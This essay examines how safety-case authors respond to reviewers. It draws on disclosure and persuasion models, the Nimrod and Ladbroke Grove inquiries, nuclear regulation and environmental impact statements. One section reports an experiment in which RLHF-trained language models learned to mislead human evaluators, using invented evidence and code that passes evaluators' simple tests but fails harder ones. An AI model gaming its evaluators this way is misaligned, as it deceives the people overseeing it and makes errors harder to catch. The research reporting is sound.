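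More recently, *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) extends the argument to an author who investigates in private. In its model, the sender can misreport her findings only to a limited extent. In equilibrium, the receiver is as sceptical as possible about her claims and learns everything she has discovered. Buhl and colleagues ask for similar scepticism when they place the burden of proof on the author.

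More subtly, an author might choose an investigation that is likely to produce a favourable answer. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calculates how much someone can gain this way when the audience knows what he is doing. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The law requires the prosecutor to report all his findings, but he chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, even though she knows how he designed the investigation.

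The same method applies to a safety review. Suppose the author and the reviewer both start with a 70% probability that the system is safe, and the reviewer accepts a system only if the evidence raises this to 95%. With no evidence she would accept nothing, and with perfect evidence she would accept 70% of systems. The author's best plan is a test that every safe system passes and that as many unsafe systems pass as the reviewer's bar allows. If q is the share of unsafe systems that pass, then

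0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30q) = 0.95

which makes q about 0.12. The reviewer accepts 0.70/0.95, or about 73.7%, of all systems, and about 12% of the unsafe ones get through. A higher bar leaves the author less room:

| Probability of safety the reviewer requires | Highest possible acceptance rate | Unsafe systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87.5% | 58% |
| 90% | 77.8% | 26% |
| 95% | 73.7% | 12% |
| 99% | 70.7% | 2% |

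At the 95% bar, an author who cares only about acceptance gains less than four percentage points over one who reveals everything. To gain even that much, the author must devise a test that catches 88% of unsafe systems. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other communication game would let the author gain more, so this gain is an upper limit for audiences of this kind.

Acceptance can keep tracking safety, however badly the author wants to pass, if the reviewer sets a high bar and understands the author's incentives. This is the best argument against the thesis that rewarding acceptance spoils safety cases.

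### Do real reviews meet the conditions?

Unravelling works on facts that the reviewer can verify and knows the author has. A test certificate qualifies if the governors know that the installer ran the test. His assurance that he searched thoroughly for hazards doesn't, because he would give it whether or not he had. The governors also can't learn anything from his silence about a child crouching below the beam if they haven't thought of that possibility. Milgrom and Roberts's result requires a decision-maker who already knows which facts matter, so the knowledge imbalance between author and reviewer is a direct obstacle to it.

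Human reviewers may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. In experiments, people tend to be too trusting about information that others leave out, and unravelling then fails. Even full disclosure may not be enough, because a reviewer with little time to read can miss information that was disclosed, as the Nimrod reviewers did.

A deeper limitation is that scepticism can extract only what the author already knows. Escudé's receiver learns everything the sender has discovered, but this doesn't help if the sender has not looked. An author who expects to reveal every hazard he finds, and to face a delay for each, has a reason to find fewer. The reviewer can treat a thin search as bad news too, but only if she can observe how thorough it was. This is the same problem as the unmeasured task in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

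The limit on persuasion holds only if the reviewer knows how the author produced the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that being able to hide results gains the author nothing, provided that the reviewer knows which investigation he chose and can verify whatever he reports. They think drug trials come close to this condition, because companies submit the design to the FDA beforehand and departing from it invalidates the study. An author who chooses his tests privately, and can add more when the first ones disappoint him, does not meet this condition.

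Suppose every author secretly makes ten tries, but the reviewer assumes that each pass came from a single try. With the figures used earlier, she will put the probability of safety just above 95% after a pass and accept the system. She will accept nearly all the safe systems and 65% of the unsafe ones, for an overall acceptance rate of about 90%, well above the supposed maximum of 73.7%. The theorem is still correct, but it assumes that the reviewer knows about the retries.

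The reviewer's starting belief also matters. If she already thinks a system has a 96% chance of being safe and her bar is 95%, she will accept it without evidence. An informative test can then only hurt the author's chances of acceptance. Most of the people involved in the Nimrod safety case seem to have started with a belief like this.

Finally, the reviewer in these models rejects any system that doesn't meet her standard, and she faces no consequences for doing so. A real reviewer who refuses may delay a project, anger a customer or face a commander who wants the aircraft. The optimistic results may be a fair approximation when the regulator knows the technology well, agrees the tests in advance and can refuse without serious consequences. They are much less reassuring when a system is new and only its developer understands it.

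### An experiment that rewarded approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a language model is rewarded for something close to a reviewer's approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method for training chatbots. People judge a sample of a model's answers, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to imitate their judgements. Training then adjusts the language model to score well with the reward model.

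The experiment used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. They hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could write their own tests. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and none knew which version of the model had produced the work.

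Training raised the evaluators' approval but barely changed how often the models were right. Wen and colleagues also measured how often the evaluators accepted the wrong answer on questions that both versions had got wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
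| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's output as on the original's. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers from both versions. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. The researchers also trained models on true correctness instead of approval. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This comparison is the best evidence that the choice of target caused the problem, because a general side effect of training should have appeared in both groups.

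Nobody told the models to mislead anyone, but their answers changed in ways that made errors harder to catch. On the reading task, they defended wrong choices with more consistent arguments, selective quotations and more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests. In one illustration, evaluators still accepted the trained model's code even though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, against 58.3% for the earlier version.

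The models trained on substitutes for the approval of the people who later judged them. For the reading task, the substitutes were reward models built from other people's judgements. For programming, the reward was a pass on the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests. This substitute agreed with human judgements almost as well as two humans agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). Habits learned from a substitute also worked on real people. But the programming reward was crude, since a model could earn it while failing every harder test, and it may have exaggerated the effect.

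The experiment's models were also small and weak by present standards, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so its percentages are no guide to what current models would do. They don't transfer directly to safety cases either, because a reviewer in industry usually has more than ten minutes and can question the author, whereas these evaluators could only judge finished work as right or wrong. But Wen and colleagues could count the mistaken approvals because they had an answer key. A safety-case reviewer has no answer key when she decides, so if she has started to accept more unsafe systems, she may not find out until one hurts somebody.

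## What do authors improve when review is the goal?

Without an answer key, a safety-case reviewer has to judge from the document and her own knowledge. Kelly warned in a 2008 article, *Are Safety Cases Working?*, that reviewers often lack the skill to do this well. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* summarises the seven "traps" he described. One is an imbalance of skills, in which people recognise that assembling a safety case takes skill but often overlook the skill it takes to challenge one. Sujan and colleagues found that many of the industries they studied poorly define what counts as an acceptable demonstration of safety, which makes review harder for regulators who are already short of staff.

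A reviewer in this position will tend to rely on quick checks. She can see whether the case covers every item on a list, follows the expected format, and contains any sentences she can fault. The author with 100 hours to divide treated "presentation" as one activity, but it includes at least improving the case's completeness, format and defensibility. An author can improve all three without learning anything new about how the system could hurt someone.

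Much of the evidence that authors do this comes from Haddon-Cave's Nimrod inquiry, which listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general. Seven of the twelve fit one of these three substitutes for insight, though Haddon-Cave did not group them by cause.

| Where the trouble lies | Haddon-Cave's shortcomings |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Excessive length and detail; minor hazards given as much attention as catastrophic ones; elaborate collections of decades-old design records; cost out of proportion to the risk |
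| Format | Obscure language; repetitive, mechanical documents written only for compliance |
| Defensibility | Arguing that a platform is safe instead of examining why it might be unsafe |
| Distance from the system | Routine outsourcing to consultants; too little input from operators and maintainers; ignoring the effects of age |
| Checking and use | Audits of process instead of substance; finished cases left on shelves |

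The list is one investigator's judgement, and it gives no figures for how common each fault was. But Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has met many of the same problems. In a guide for its inspectors, ONR reprints Haddon-Cave's list and adds a longer one from its own experience. Some of the faults also have simpler explanations than a wish to please the reviewer. For example, a consultant who has never seen the aircraft will miss hazards even if he sincerely tries to find them.

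### Completeness

Completeness is easy to check. The reviewer goes through the clauses of a standard, or the lines of the hazard log, and ticks each one that has an entry, without needing to know whether the entry is right.

At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, Major Holden, a former railway inspector, said that audits lacked "penetration". As Haddon-Cave recounts, Holden had found that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice. They seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Holden thought some auditors might lack the skill to ask, and others might believe their job was only to confirm that the company was following the case the regulator had accepted.

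When reviewers measure completeness against the author's own list of hazards, finding a hazard can make the case look worse. Suppose the author has closed 60 of the 100 hazards in his log. If he adds and closes 50 trivial hazards, the share of closed hazards rises to 73%. If he instead discovers ten serious hazards that he cannot yet resolve, the share falls to 55%, although he now understands the system much better.

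Equal treatment of hazards has a similar effect. Suppose a team has 400 hours to analyse 200 hazards and spends two hours on each. If only four of the hazards could destroy the aircraft, those four get eight hours in total, or 2% of the effort. A reviewer will still find every hazard covered to the same standard. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases give minor hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones and fail to highlight the few that matter most.

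A complete list can also miss the connections between its items. ONR has seen cases that analyse external hazards separately even when one can cause another, such as an earthquake and a tsunami. The analyst could complete both entries correctly without considering a tsunami hitting a plant that the earthquake has already damaged. The Nimrod's valve, duct and dry bay were similarly dangerous in combination. Large projects can make the same mistake with whole documents. ONR describes complex cases that companies assemble from many separately approved reports and then assume are fit for purpose because every report is signed.

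The better kind of completeness covers the system and how people use it. ONR asks for an analysis of all activities and modes of operation, including start-up and shutdown. An author who worked through the phases of a Nimrod flight this way would have had to ask the crew when the hot duct was in use. Several witnesses at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry made a similar point about consulting the people who do the work. Mr Brown, the Assistant Chief Inspector of Railways, said from personal experience that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Senior executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were.

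This kind of completeness doesn't require equal detail everywhere. Cullen thought a safety case didn't need to set out how the company had examined every risk, as long as it indicated the methods and where to find the details. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid advised that the case for an old system should concentrate on finding its hazards and inadequate controls. They thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the case that somebody should have written when the system was new. A reviewer who follows this advice has a harder job, because she must ask how the author searched and whether he put his effort in the right place.

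### Format

Safety cases usually follow fairly standard formats, as the podcast The Safety of Work notes, so a reviewer soon learns what a proper one looks like. For example, in a Goal Structuring Notation diagram, every claim needs support and every finished branch must end in evidence. A reviewer can see whether a diagram follows these rules without knowing anything about the system.

In one of Kelly's traps, the "approximation to the truth", an author draws a box with the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, and connects it to the hazard log as evidence. The diagram follows the rules, but it leaves out the hard part of the argument, which is why each measure is good enough. The Military Aviation Authority adds that such approximations can discourage people from thinking further about the hazards.

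Kelly also warned about "prescriptive" safety cases. Their authors may work through a standard clause by clause until they lose sight of the system, or offer a "parade of detail" that seems convincing but never forms an argument. He thought companies should worry when every safety case in an industry starts to look the same. Sujan and colleagues report a similar problem in the car industry, where the safety standard ISO 26262 did much to spread safety cases. Many of these cases concentrate on the development process, and the worst are bulky documents that do little more than comply with the letter of the standard.

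Haddon-Cave called the production of military safety cases a "secretarial exercise" because it was so mechanical, and secretaries at consultancy firms had prepared some of them. If someone with no knowledge of an aircraft can produce a document that passes review, a reviewer can learn almost nothing about the aircraft from the document's format.

Goal Structuring Notation came out of research at York in the 1990s that tried to make safety arguments explicit, but two of its strongest supporters worry about its effect on readers. Kelly thought that complex, coloured, hyperlinked diagrams dazzle people and make both authors and reviewers overconfident. He and Ibrahim Habli, also of York, wrote that a diagram can create an "illusion of truth". Haddon-Cave, who had seen drawings several yards long, warned of the "false comfort in complexity".

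Psychologists have tested whether technical detail added for show sways readers, although mostly with readers unlike safety reviewers. In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of the research described in two abstracts. He added a sentence with a meaningless equation to one abstract, chosen at random. A little over 60% of those trained in the humanities and social sciences rated the abstract with the equation higher. Slightly under half of those trained in mathematics, science or technology did, so the equation did not improve ratings among the people best able to judge it.

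An earlier experiment by Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008), *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found a similar difference. Irrelevant facts about the brain made poor psychological explanations more satisfying to novices and to students on a neuroscience course, but not to experts. The evidence that pictures persuade people is weaker. A 2008 study reported that people found scientific arguments more credible with a brain image beside them, but when Robert Michael and colleagues (2013) repeated the test ten times with nearly 2,000 people, they found little or no effect.

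Most safety reviewers have technical training, which makes them more like the groups that were not swayed by the decoration. They also have weeks or months with a case and can ask the author to explain an equation, whereas Eriksson's participants read short abstracts and had nothing at stake. The risk is greater when reviewers judge work outside their own field. A structural engineer assessing a calculation of software reliability may be no better placed than a sociologist judging an equation. ONR has seen cases where impressive-looking probabilistic analyses rest on scant or unreliable data and the summaries do not make this clear to decision-makers. The experiments make Kelly's worry about technical display plausible for reviewers outside their specialism, but give much less support to the idea that a diagram alone can win over an expert.

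A format is useful when it makes gaps harder to hide. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, proposes separating two arguments that authors often mix. The "risk argument" contains only claims with a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. A "confidence argument" gives reasons to trust part of the risk argument, such as the competence of the staff who ran a test. In the school gate's case, the light beam belongs to the risk argument and the installer's training certificate to the confidence argument. Once the two are separate, a reviewer can see whether the safety case has ten pages about certificates and only half a page about the beam.

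Hawkins also requires the author to look for challenges to each level of the argument before drawing the next. This step goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1950s model of reasoning underlies the notations that safety engineers use. Toulmin's model includes "rebuttals", circumstances in which a claim might not hold. The symbols Hawkins lists for his diagrams don't include one for a rebuttal, though other researchers have proposed notations for arguing both sides. An author who uses the usual symbols therefore has to remember to look for objections without a prompt from the diagram.

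### Defensibility

Hawkins says that a safety case should communicate a "defensible" argument. A claim can be easy to defend because it is true and has good evidence, or because the author has worded it so that nobody can show it to be false.

A reviewer can test this kind of defensibility from her desk by trying to fault each sentence. If she can't, she will find it hard to justify a refusal. The author can make the case easier to defend by narrowing his claims. For example, the claim that he has dealt with "all identified hazards" stays true however many he has missed, and is easier to defend if he identifies fewer.

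ONR describes several other ways difficulties disappear from a safety case. An author may assume early on that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive the same fire, then treat the assumption as a fact in later chapters. Another may move an unsolved problem into a plan for future work with no firm date. Companies also use expert judgement to fill gaps in the evidence, and ONR observes that the experts usually conclude that no further work or spending is needed. Impartial experts should sometimes conclude that more is needed. ONR links these habits to a "good news culture", which it thinks may come from an assumption that the plant is safe.

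The temptation is worse when the safety case is started after the design is finished, because a thorough analysis might then force the company to choose between an expensive redesign and limits on how people use the product. In what Kelly calls an "apologetic" safety case, the author instead gathers what evidence there is and argues that the product "doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because..." Some of these arguments are correct, since a fault can be harmless, but the author has to reach the same conclusion whether or not it is.

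The law can also encourage authors to write defensively. British safety law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change* reports that people increasingly take ALARP to mean as low as the regulator will permit. Different inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation, and the operator suffers the consequences of guessing wrong, so it may be rational to do more than the law requires. The Forum thinks the effort of demonstrating safety is starting to diverge from the work of achieving it, though this is an impression from its participants' discussions and the Forum offers no measurements. Over-compliance can also make a plant safer if the regulator asks for the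 right things.

Some supporters of safety cases openly value them as protection for the company. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins repeat seven claimed benefits of the method that an earlier review had collected. One is that it is a practical, robust way to establish due diligence, meaning proof that a company took proper care. That proof is most valuable to the company after an accident.

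Real safety arguments are often easy to attack on logical grounds, even though defensive wording should make them hard to attack. William Greenwell and colleagues (2006) studied three published safety cases, two about airspace management and one about a Swiss nuclear waste repository. They combined the faults they found with a survey of the general literature on bad reasoning to produce a list of 33 fallacies in eight groups. One group is vague or ambiguous language, and another is the omission of key evidence. Both can make a case look stronger than it is to someone who doesn't question it.

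Three cases are too few to show how common any fallacy is, and a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. The study also can't show whether the authors meant to protect themselves. Some of the fallacies it found, such as circular reasoning, make a claim easier to attack once a reviewer notices them, so carelessness is at least as likely as self-protection. If so, some authors may not have to write very defensibly because their reviewers don't question their arguments closely enough.

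A good defence is to give the reviewer claims she could prove wrong. Under ONR's principles, a safety case should clearly present its potential weaknesses, for example in the summary or main conclusions, along with the measures that address them. McDermid and Kelly pointed out that no system is absolutely safe and that most enter service with limitations. They advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe, and to indicate where controls still need work. But ONR also warns that undue pessimism can mislead people who use the case to make decisions, because they can no longer tell which risks deserve their attention.

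### One hazard, written up twice

Hawkins illustrates his method with a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. Too much insulin can cause hypoglycaemia, which is dangerously low blood sugar. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the case defines routine use by reference to the user's guide. The two entries below are invented. An author might write the first to satisfy a reviewer:

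> **Hypoglycaemia from excess insulin.** The pump delivered the correct dose, within the permitted margin, in all 200 tests. The user's guide instructs patients to check each dose before confirming it. The risk in routine use is as low as reasonably practicable. *Status: closed.*

An author who wanted to find something out might write this instead:

> **Hypoglycaemia from excess insulin.** The pump delivers whatever dose the patient enters, so the team looked for ways to enter a wrong one. They watched 30 patients set a dose at home in the evening. Two missed the decimal point and entered 15 units instead of 1.5, and the pump accepted both. The team does not know how often this would happen in a year of ordinary use. They propose that the pump should ask for a second entry whenever a dose is more than three times the patient's usual one, and will repeat the trial with that change. *Status: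 open.*

Everything in the closed entry could be true. It covers the hazard, uses the standard phrase about risk and is very hard to fault. Even a patient who took ten times too much insulin would not disprove it, because he had not checked the dose as the guide instructed and so was not using the pump routinely. Hawkins defines routine use to make clear what the claim covers, but the same definition can let an author avoid accounting for how patients behave.

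The open entry gives a reviewer much more to criticise. Thirty patients is a small sample, the yearly rate is unknown, and nobody has explained why the limit should be three times the usual dose instead of two. The entry also adds an unresolved hazard to the log. But of the two entries, only the open one could lead anyone to change the pump. A skilled reviewer would prefer it for that reason, while one who mainly counts open hazards would send it back.

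The 200 tests in the closed entry would have come out the same whether or not patients misplace decimal points, because the testers always entered the dose they intended. The tests can raise confidence that the pump is safe in patients' hands without providing any evidence of whether it is. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), Drew Rae and Rob Alexander call an activity "probatively blind" when it makes people more confident about safety than the knowledge it provides can justify.

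Rae and Alexander developed the idea from historical examples, many of them from accident records. These show that the problem occurs, but not how often, because nobody investigates a blind activity when years of safe operation happen to follow it. Hindsight also makes it easier to see which test would have mattered. Even so, the idea explains why an author may sincerely value work that adds nothing, since watching the pump pass 200 times reassures him before the reviewer reads the case.

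### Confirmation bias and the wish to pass

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a broader criticism in a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in certification and regulation. She argued that asking people to argue that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. Hawkins, who supports safety cases, takes the criticism seriously and says that making a good case also requires trying to understand why the system may be unsafe.

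Confirmation bias and the pursuit of acceptance can produce identical documents, but bias can operate without a reviewer. An engineer writing a safety case only for himself would still notice the 200 successful tests more easily than what those tests didn't cover. Someone writing to pass review may see the contrary evidence and leave it out. The widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" resembles the bias Leveson describes, but the silence of BAE's managers at the handover doesn't, because the inquiry found it was deliberate.

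Bias and deliberate omission may need different remedies. A biased author doesn't realise that he is leaving anything out, so taking away the reward for acceptance would do little for him. An instruction to list ways the system could kill someone might help him more, but it would do less for an author who already has such a list and keeps it to himself. One problem can also aggravate the other. Hawkins notes that writing a case after development is complete increases the pressure to show that the system is safe, and with it the likelihood of confirmation bias.

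Habli and colleagues accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible, but they reject some other objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that companies only write safety cases at the end of development. More damagingly for the method as a whole, they admit that they found almost no research testing how safety cases work, and they call the evidence for the method's value poor. The main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. All three authors work at York, where researchers did much to develop the method, so they had little reason to understate the evidence in its favour. The lack of research also leaves Leveson's charge largely untested.

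Writing a safety case may even reduce confirmation bias, since it forces the author to put his reasons where others can examine them. A contributor to *Measurement + Control*, a mailing-list discussion about system safety, argued this in reply to Leveson, writing that some bias is inevitable in any demonstration of safety and that making the reasons explicit should help to combat it. But the contributor also regretted how many safety arguments people had put together retrospectively, because each one supported Leveson's position and made it harder to object that this was not the proper use of a safety case.

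## Why do authors answer review with more pages?

Making a safety case more complete, better formatted or easier to defend usually makes it longer. John Fingleton, an economist who led an independent taskforce on nuclear regulation for the British government, describes this happening across the country's nuclear industry in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025). He reports that operators overcomplicate their solutions to avoid challenges from regulators, which has made safety cases longer and more technical. Regulators then find the cases harder to review, and he thinks the people who use them may lose sight of what matters.

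Authors can have several reasons for adding pages in response to review, most of them honest, even though a longer document takes more work to write and gives critics more to attack.

### Four reasons to add a page

Authors add some pages to answer questions before reviewers ask them. The installer of the school gate might expect a governor to ask whether heavy rain affects the light beam, and so add three pages on wet weather. According to Fingleton, nuclear operators often do extra safety-case work, or add another hazard control, because they expect this to take much less effort than persuading the regulator that nothing more is necessary. During the British assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, the designers added high-efficiency filters to two ventilation systems. The change was expensive, and it cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

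Authors add other pages to protect themselves from blame. Fingleton told the Prime Minister that the regulatory system punishes failure but cannot reward success, and that people use "complex procedures as protection". If something goes wrong, they can show how well they followed the process. The installer will never get into trouble for including the pages on rain, but if he leaves them out and there is an accident on a wet day, somebody might ask why. Writing a risk down can also feel like dealing with it. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a consultancy's summary of the Nimrod inquiry, quotes a warning that people can come to treat a safety case as a paper vault "into which risks may be safely deposited and forgotten about".

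Length can also show effort. Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases were often long to provide "invoice justification" and a "thud factor", the impression a heavy report makes when it lands on a desk. Customers who cannot judge an analysis can still see how much of it they have bought. Some of the consultants who produced this paperwork privately called it "bumpf". Fingleton similarly complains that nuclear consultancies thrive on complexity and have little incentive to be efficient. A firm that charges by the day earns more from a longer document, even if the extra pages don't prevent any questions.

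Finally, an author may want to hide a weakness. If he has to disclose a bad test result, he can put it on page 2,300 and hope nobody reads that far. This is the only one of the four motives that requires bad faith, and the hardest to prove. Even the Nimrod safety case is not a clear example, because BAE's reports showed the open hazards. Their length may have discouraged readers, but QinetiQ, which read none of them, would probably have missed the hazards in a short report too.

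A reviewer can't tell from the pages which of these motives produced them. In a large company, all of them may shape the same document. An engineer may add pages to avoid a query, a lawyer to prepare for a future inquiry and a consultant to bill for more work.

### The author's sum

The wish to avoid questions is enough to make a safety case grow. Suppose an author could write a new 20-page section in 2 days. He thinks it would cut the chance of a query from the reviewer by 5 percentage points, and a query would delay him by 60 days. On average, the section saves 0.05 × 60 = 3 days, one more than it takes to write, so he adds it. If the next section would take as long and save as much, he adds that too. He should stop only when a section that takes 2 days to write would cut the chance of a query by less than 2/60, or about 3.3 points.

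In practice, the author would answer the most likely questions first. If each section reduces the chance of a query by a tenth less than the section before it, the first five reduce it by 5, 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 and 3.28 percentage points. The author writes the first four, which adds 80 pages to the safety case.

These numbers are invented, and in one respect they probably understate the temptation, because a day's delay to a large project costs far more than a day of one engineer's writing. Fingleton gives an example from Winfrith, a nuclear site where contractors were removing asbestos from an old reactor. After four years of progress, a change of regulators led to the approved work plan being withdrawn, and the site operator had to get an extra licence. The work did not change, but the delay lasted a year and cost about £8.5 million, or some £23,000 a day. People who have been through such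 a delay will readily pay for a few more sections to avoid another.

The author's sum also leaves out his readers' time. At 10 pages an hour, a 20-page section takes each reader 2 hours, so eight readers spend 16 hours on it, or 2 working days. The section then takes 4 days of work in total and saves the author 3. It could still be worthwhile overall if the query would have taken up the readers' time too, but the author has no reason to work that out. He may also be writing for several reviewers with different interests. Fingleton found that a single defence project can have as many as six regulators, and any of them might ask the question that causes the delay.

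Once enough authors add a section, reviewers come to expect it. If every other installer's case has three pages on rain, a case without them looks careless and is more likely to draw a query. Fingleton describes a similar ratchet in "relevant good practice", the accepted methods British companies use to show they have reduced a risk far enough. The evidence in the latest plant's safety case can become the standard for the next plant, even if the risk is no greater.

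The 5 points are the weakest part of the sum, because they are the author's guess about how the regulator will behave. One nuclear operator told the taskforce that it had not adopted modular manufacturing, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like it. The regulator said nobody had asked. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, by contrast, argued for proportionate earthquake controls on a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months. So authors may often overestimate how much trouble a shorter case would cause. But regulators add to the uncertainty when, as Fingleton complains, they call something "not good enough" without saying what would be.

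### Eighty hours to read it

Suppose a reviewer has 80 hours for a safety case and reads 10 pages an hour, so she can read 800 pages. The case has one serious flaw, on a single page, and she has a 70% chance of noticing it if she reads that page. If the case is longer than 800 pages, she picks the pages she reads at random.

| Length of the case | Share she can read | Chance that she finds the flaw |
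|---|---|---|
| 400 pages | All of it, with 40 hours to spare | 70% |
| 800 pages | All of it | 70% |
| 1,600 pages | 50% | 35% |
| 4,000 pages | 20% | 14% |
| 8,000 pages | 10% | 7% |

A longer safety case can make mistakes harder to find even if nothing in it is false or misleading. An author who honestly answers every question he can think of will hide his own mistakes just as well as one who is trying to hide something.

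A competent reviewer would choose her pages rather than pick them at random, starting with the summary and the hazard log, then going to the parts that worry her most. Suppose she picks out the 800 most suspicious pages in the 4,000-page case, and there is an 80% chance that the flaw is among them. She then finds it 56% of the time, which is much better than the 14% from random selection and not far below the result for the short case.

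However, she has to choose those pages using the author's summary. If he sincerely believes that a hazard is minor, he will describe it as minor, and she will be less likely to look there. If he knows about the flaw and steers her away from it, the chance that it is among her 800 pages might fall to 5%, and she would find it only 3.5% of the time. The summary has no such effect in the 400-page case, because she reads everything. The outcome therefore depends more on the author's account of what is important as the document gets longer.

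Some flaws also involve more than one page. Suppose page 300 describes a hot pipe as in use only while the engines are starting, but a crew checklist on page 2,900 has it running throughout the flight. Each page looks fine by itself. Say a reviewer who reads all of a 400-page case again has a 70% chance of noticing such a contradiction. If she reads 800 of 4,000 pages at random, she has only about a 4% chance of reading both relevant pages and under a 3% chance of noticing the contradiction.

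Hiring more reviewers only partly solves this. Ten people could divide the 4,000 pages, finish in 40 hours each, and find the single-page flaw 70% of the time. But if they divided the pages at random, one person would get both halves of the contradiction only one time in ten. Unless the reviewers compared notes, they would find the contradiction about 7% of the time. A searchable document helps only a reviewer who already suspects a problem with the pipe.

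The calculation is unfair to long documents in that it assumes the flawed page is in the case however long the case is. An author who cuts 4,000 pages to 400 may cut that page too, and then the reviewer cannot find the flaw by reading.

### Nobody has to be brief

Most writers have a good reason to keep things short: they want people to understand them. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) that American administrative law has removed this reason. Her main example is how the Environmental Protection Agency makes pollution rules. The law requires the agency to consider everything that companies and campaigners send in about a proposed rule, but it doesn't limit how much they send or make them sort or condense it first. Wagner calls this lack of screening "filter failure".

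Filter failure leads to what she calls "information capture", in which somebody gains control of a regulatory decision by using far more information than they need to make their point. Well-funded groups send the agency a constant stream of technical comments, letters, follow-up memoranda and petitions. The issues multiply and become more technical, until groups with less money can no longer afford to read the record or reply to it. When they drop out, the agency loses the people who would have challenged weak material and helped it identify what matters, and the remaining participants can prevail without having to win the argument.

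Older theories of regulatory capture mostly depended on officials who sympathised with an industry or gave in to it. Information capture can defeat even officials determined to resist it. Wagner also insists that it can be inadvertent. If the rules reward people for sending more, the side that can afford to send more will gain an advantage even if it isn't trying to manipulate anyone. This fits the author's calculation, in which no one intends to overwhelm the reviewer.

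A safety regulator should find it easier than a rulemaking agency to insist on a filter, because a safety case is supposed to be comprehensible and she can refuse to accept one that isn't. But she is likely to have less help checking the information. In Wagner's account of rulemaking, rival groups help to check it until they can no longer afford to, whereas a confidential safety case usually has no rival readers from the start.

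Fingleton reports that some nuclear regulators cope with overcomplicated safety cases by outsourcing much of their assessment work, which he thinks weakens their direct scrutiny. The person who can reject a safety case then relies on a contractor's summary instead of reading it. In some cases, a consultant also wrote the safety case itself.

### What page counts show

Outsiders can't easily measure confidential safety cases, but they can measure environmental impact statements, which American federal agencies have to publish. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), an agency must consider a major project's environmental effects before committing to it, for example before approving a pipeline on federal land. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency writes an impact statement. It publishes a draft, takes public comments, and replies to them in the final version.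 Opponents can then argue in court that the statement is inadequate. The agency is therefore the author, and the commenters and the judge are its reviewers.

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) counted the pages of 656 final statements. The rules of the Council, a White House body, said that a final statement should normally be shorter than 150 pages, or 300 for unusually large or complicated projects. The average statement had 661 pages and the median had 447. Appendices added another 1,042 pages on average. Only 27% of the statements had 300 pages or fewer. The count is slightly unfair because it includes summaries, contents pages and other material that the limits didn't cover. When the Council left this material out for the 2018 statements, 49% still exceeded 300 pages.

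In the same figures, the average statement grew by 86 pages, or 15%, between the draft and the final version, and the median length of the appendices rose from 180 pages to 423. Public comments and the agency's replies typically accounted for most of the growth in the statements, and added comments also explain why some of the appendices grew. This record of comments and replies is useful to a judge and isn't padding. The drafts are better evidence that agencies write defensively, because they averaged 575 pages before anyone had formally commented.

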